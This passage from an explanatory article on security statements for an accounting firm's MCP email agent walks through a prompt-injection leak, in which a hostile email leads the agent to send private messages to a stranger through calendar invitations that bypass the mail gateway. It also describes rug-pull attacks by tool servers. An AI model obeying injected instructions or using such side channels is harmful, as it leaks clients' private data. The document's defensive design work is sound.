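3. The model calls the calendar tool with the stranger's address and the copied message.
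4. The calendar server passes the event to the calendar service, which the sandbox allows.
5. The calendar service emails the invitation, including the description, to the stranger.

The calendar service sends this email without going through the mail gateway, so the allowlist doesn't block it and the approval screen doesn't appear. All four guarantees in the table remain true, because the allowlist and user approval guarantees cover only email that the mail gateway sends. A reader could easily have taken those two to mean that the agent can't contact strangers without approval, as the firm's own designers did.

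The Model Context Protocol project describes a demonstration in which a calendar event carried a hostile instruction to an agent, and concludes that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session. The accounting firm's calendar tool looks harmless by itself, but an agent that also reads the inbox can use it to leak private messages.

### Revising the statement and the design

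The firm can correct the statement immediately by adding one sentence: "The agent can also send information to anyone by inviting them to a calendar event." The accountant can then turn off the calendar tool until the firm fixes the design.

The simplest fix would be to show the accountant every event before the agent creates it, as the protocol's maintainers recommend for sensitive operations. This would add perhaps 5 approvals a day to the existing 8. In the example, the accountant could see the stranger's address before approving the event. But this wouldn't stop a malicious calendar server, which holds the calendar login and could add a guest after the approval.

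The firm therefore moves the calendar login to a second gateway under its own control. The sandbox now lets the calendar server connect only to this gateway, which can create events in one private calendar. The gateway checks guests against the same list of 140 addresses and asks the accountant about anyone else. It also refuses changes to existing events, since the agent or the server could otherwise create an event with no guests and add a guest later. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends a similar measure, a filtering proxy that restricts outgoing connections to specific addresses and methods.

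The second gateway has a cost. The firm has to maintain another program, and that program joins the trusted computing base. The core of the revised statement reads:

> **Version 1.1, 5 October 2026**
>
> The agent cannot send an email or a calendar invitation to an address outside the firm's list unless the accountant approves that exact message or invitation. The mail and calendar gateways enforce this rule, even if an outside sender controls everything the model writes or the calendar server is malicious. We assume that the agent has only its three tools and that the gateways are the only route to the mailbox and the calendar. We also assume that the gateways, the sandbox and the operating system work correctly, that only the firm's owner edits the list, and that the model's provider and the calendar service keep our data private. The agent may still send one client's records to another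 client on the list, or to a listed group address whose members we do not control. It may put false information in a reply or an event. Anyone who can open the private calendar can read what the agent writes there. The accountant may approve a harmful message. These controls do not limit what the agent spends.

The new guarantee is easier to disprove than the old one. Version 1.0 described what the mail gateway would do, so the leak through the calendar didn't contradict it. Version 1.1 rules out an effect, so a tester can disprove it by finding any other way to send an unapproved invitation.

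### Mapping the controls to OWASP's list

A customer may still ask for a mapping to OWASP's ten agentic entries. The firm marks each entry "prevents", "reduces", "detects" or "not addressed". "Prevents" means a fixed rule blocks the harm described in the row, as long as the assumptions hold. "Reduces" means a control makes the harm less likely or less damaging, and "detects" means somebody will learn of it. All dates are in 2026.

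| Entry | Mark | What the mark covers | Evidence, version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Reduces | The detector withholds some hostile emails from the model | Flagged 388 of 400 planted instructions; detector 2.3, 1 September |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Prevents | Unapproved emails and invitations to unlisted addresses, but no other misuse | Refused 120 of 120 forbidden requests; gateways 1.1, 3 October |
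| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Reduces | The model and the calendar server hold no logins | Review of settings; gateways 1.1, 3 October |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Reduces | The sandbox limits what an altered calendar server can reach | Blocked 25 of 25 attempts to read files or reach other hosts; server 3.2, sandbox 1.1, 3 October |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Reduces | The sandbox also confines code that the calendar server runs | Same test as ASI04 |
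| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Not addressed | A hostile email that the detector missed stays in the inbox, and the agent may read it again weeks later | None; checked for version 1.1, 5 October |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Not addressed | Another company's agent may be writing the emails, and this agent can't tell | None; checked for version 1.1, 5 October |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Not addressed | The agent may pass another system's false message on to clients | None; checked for version 1.1, 5 October |
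| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Reduces | The approval screen shows the full message instead of the agent's summary | Accountant refused 13 of 20 planted requests; screen 1.0, 30 September |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Detects | The gateways alert the owner after five refused requests in an hour | Alert arrived in 3 of 3 drills; gateways 1.1, 4 October |

The third column matters most. ASI02 has the strongest mark in the table, but that mark covers only one kind of tool misuse. An agent that sent a client's tax return to the wrong listed address would also be misusing a tool, and nothing would stop it. The alert for ASI10 is similarly limited, because an agent that stays within its permissions never triggers a refusal.

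Another weakness is that the firm tested the accountant's approvals in September, before the screen handled invitations. A guest's address may be harder to notice in an event than in an email, so the firm should repeat the test before applying the result to invitations.

### Three poor sentences and their corrections

| Poor sentence | Correction |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot leak your email. | The agent cannot send an email or invitation to an unlisted address unless the accountant approves it. It may still send your email to the wrong person on the list. |
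| Our detector blocks 97% of attacks. | On 1 September 2026, version 2.3 flagged 388 of 400 planted instructions. The testers wrote them without seeing how the detector responded, and an attacker who can retry may succeed more often. |
| A person approves every sensitive action. | The accountant approves each email or invitation to an unlisted address. The agent writes to listed addresses and adds events without guests by itself. |

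The first sentence is false. The second reports the result correctly (388 is 97% of 400) but applies it to all attacks, including those nobody has tried. Whether the third is true depends on what "sensitive" means. A client would probably consider an email containing a tax return sensitive no matter who received it, but the firm's software checks only whether the address is on the list.

### Changes that void the statement

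The statement describes one configuration. The firm therefore lists the changes after which nobody should rely on the affected parts until someone has checked them again:

- A new tool. A file-sharing tool, for example, would give data another way out and void the assumption that the agent has only three tools.
- A new model. The gateways' guarantee would still hold, because it already assumes that an attacker controls what the model writes. The result for user approvals might not, since the new model could write more convincing messages.
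- A new version of the detector, the calendar server or either gateway. The old test results would no longer describe the software in use.
- A changed default. If an update made approvals permanent, one careless click would add a stranger to the list.
- Wider access. Someone might share the private calendar with a client or put a whole company's domain on the list.

The firm would make most of these changes itself, but the calendar server could also change without the firm noticing. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends but doesn't require that servers notify clients that have asked for such notices, so a client may not be told of a change. The NSA reports that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without another approval. It also describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented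 a harmless instruction at installation, then after its second use switched to one that made the client expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

HashiCorp calls a change like this a rug pull. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group still hasn't settled whether to treat changes after approval as versioning, grounds for a new approval, or security events. In the meantime, the accounting firm can install only version 3.2 of the calendar server, keep a copy of the approved tool descriptions, and turn the calendar tool off if its descriptions no longer match that copy. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and tool servers, includes a similar comparison against a baseline. Comparing descriptions wouldn't catch new code behind an unchanged description, so the firm also keeps the package version fixed.

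A new version of the protocol can also invalidate a security statement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed sessions, and a server may no longer offer different tools on different connections. Suppose another firm had prevented its agent from deleting events by having the server omit the deletion tool on the agent's connection. If the server then adopted the new revision, it could hide the tool only on the basis of the credentials sent with each request. A firm that missed this change might find that its agent could now delete events. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

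Since the firm may overlook some changes, it also gives the statement an expiry date of 5 January 2027.

### Two published formats

The closest published match to this format is the *Security Model* (2026) for AegisAgent, a small project that puts a gateway between agents and their tools. The *Security Model* has a version and a date, and describes nine trust boundaries, six kinds of adversary, six guarantees and nine things AegisAgent doesn't guarantee. It explains each exclusion and names the source files behind each security property, so a reviewer can look for the code.

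AegisAgent's developers promise that the software will carry out an action only in the form that a person approved, but they don't promise that approving it was wise. The accounting firm could use this exclusion for its approval screen almost unchanged. AegisAgent computes a hash of the action that the person sees, then checks it again just before the action runs. If anyone has changed the recipient in between, the action fails. The firm could copy this mechanism too, because its promise that an approval covers one exact message needs a check of this kind.

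AegisAgent's mapping to OWASP's list for language-model applications is less careful. Its developers mark prompt injection as "Closes via provenance", although they state in their exclusions that the product doesn't prevent it. They mean that a rule blocks any state-changing action triggered by untrusted outside content. They also describe their guarantees as enforced by construction, not by configuration, but this rule is part of a set of policies that they make the operator responsible for getting right.

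If sending a reply counts as changing something, the rule would also make AegisAgent block the accounting firm's replies to any stranger whose email it had labelled untrusted. The firm could label such emails `semi_trusted_customer` instead, but the protection would then depend on how well somebody assigned the labels.

Lakera sells security software for AI applications, and its *Security Framework Coverage* page maps the product to all ten agentic entries. One column covers what the product does while an agent runs, and another covers what it finds when it assesses an agent's configuration. A third, "Your architecture", lists something the customer must supply for every entry. For unexpected code execution, the customer is expected to provide sandboxing and to disable code execution where the agent doesn't need it.

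That column would help the accounting firm as a buyer. Lakera offers to screen incoming content and restrict which tools an agent may call, but it leaves strict tool scoping and input validation to the customer. The firm could infer that it would still need its own rule about who may receive email. Lakera also marks some features as planned, so readers know not to rely on them yet.

The table doesn't specify an adversary, a failure rate, a product version or a date. Many entries use verbs such as "screens" and "flags", which describe what the product does but not how often it succeeds. Lakera explains that an empty cell means the layer isn't the main place where the product addresses that risk, so a reader can't tell whether the layer contributes a little or nothing.

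The accounting firm could add a version of Lakera's third column to its own statement and name the person responsible for each assumption. Version 1.1 assumes that only the owner edits the list of recipients, so the owner's name would go there. In a firm of three accountants, no one is obviously responsible for the assumption that the gateways are the only route to the mailbox. Someone would have to agree to check it whenever the firm installs new software.
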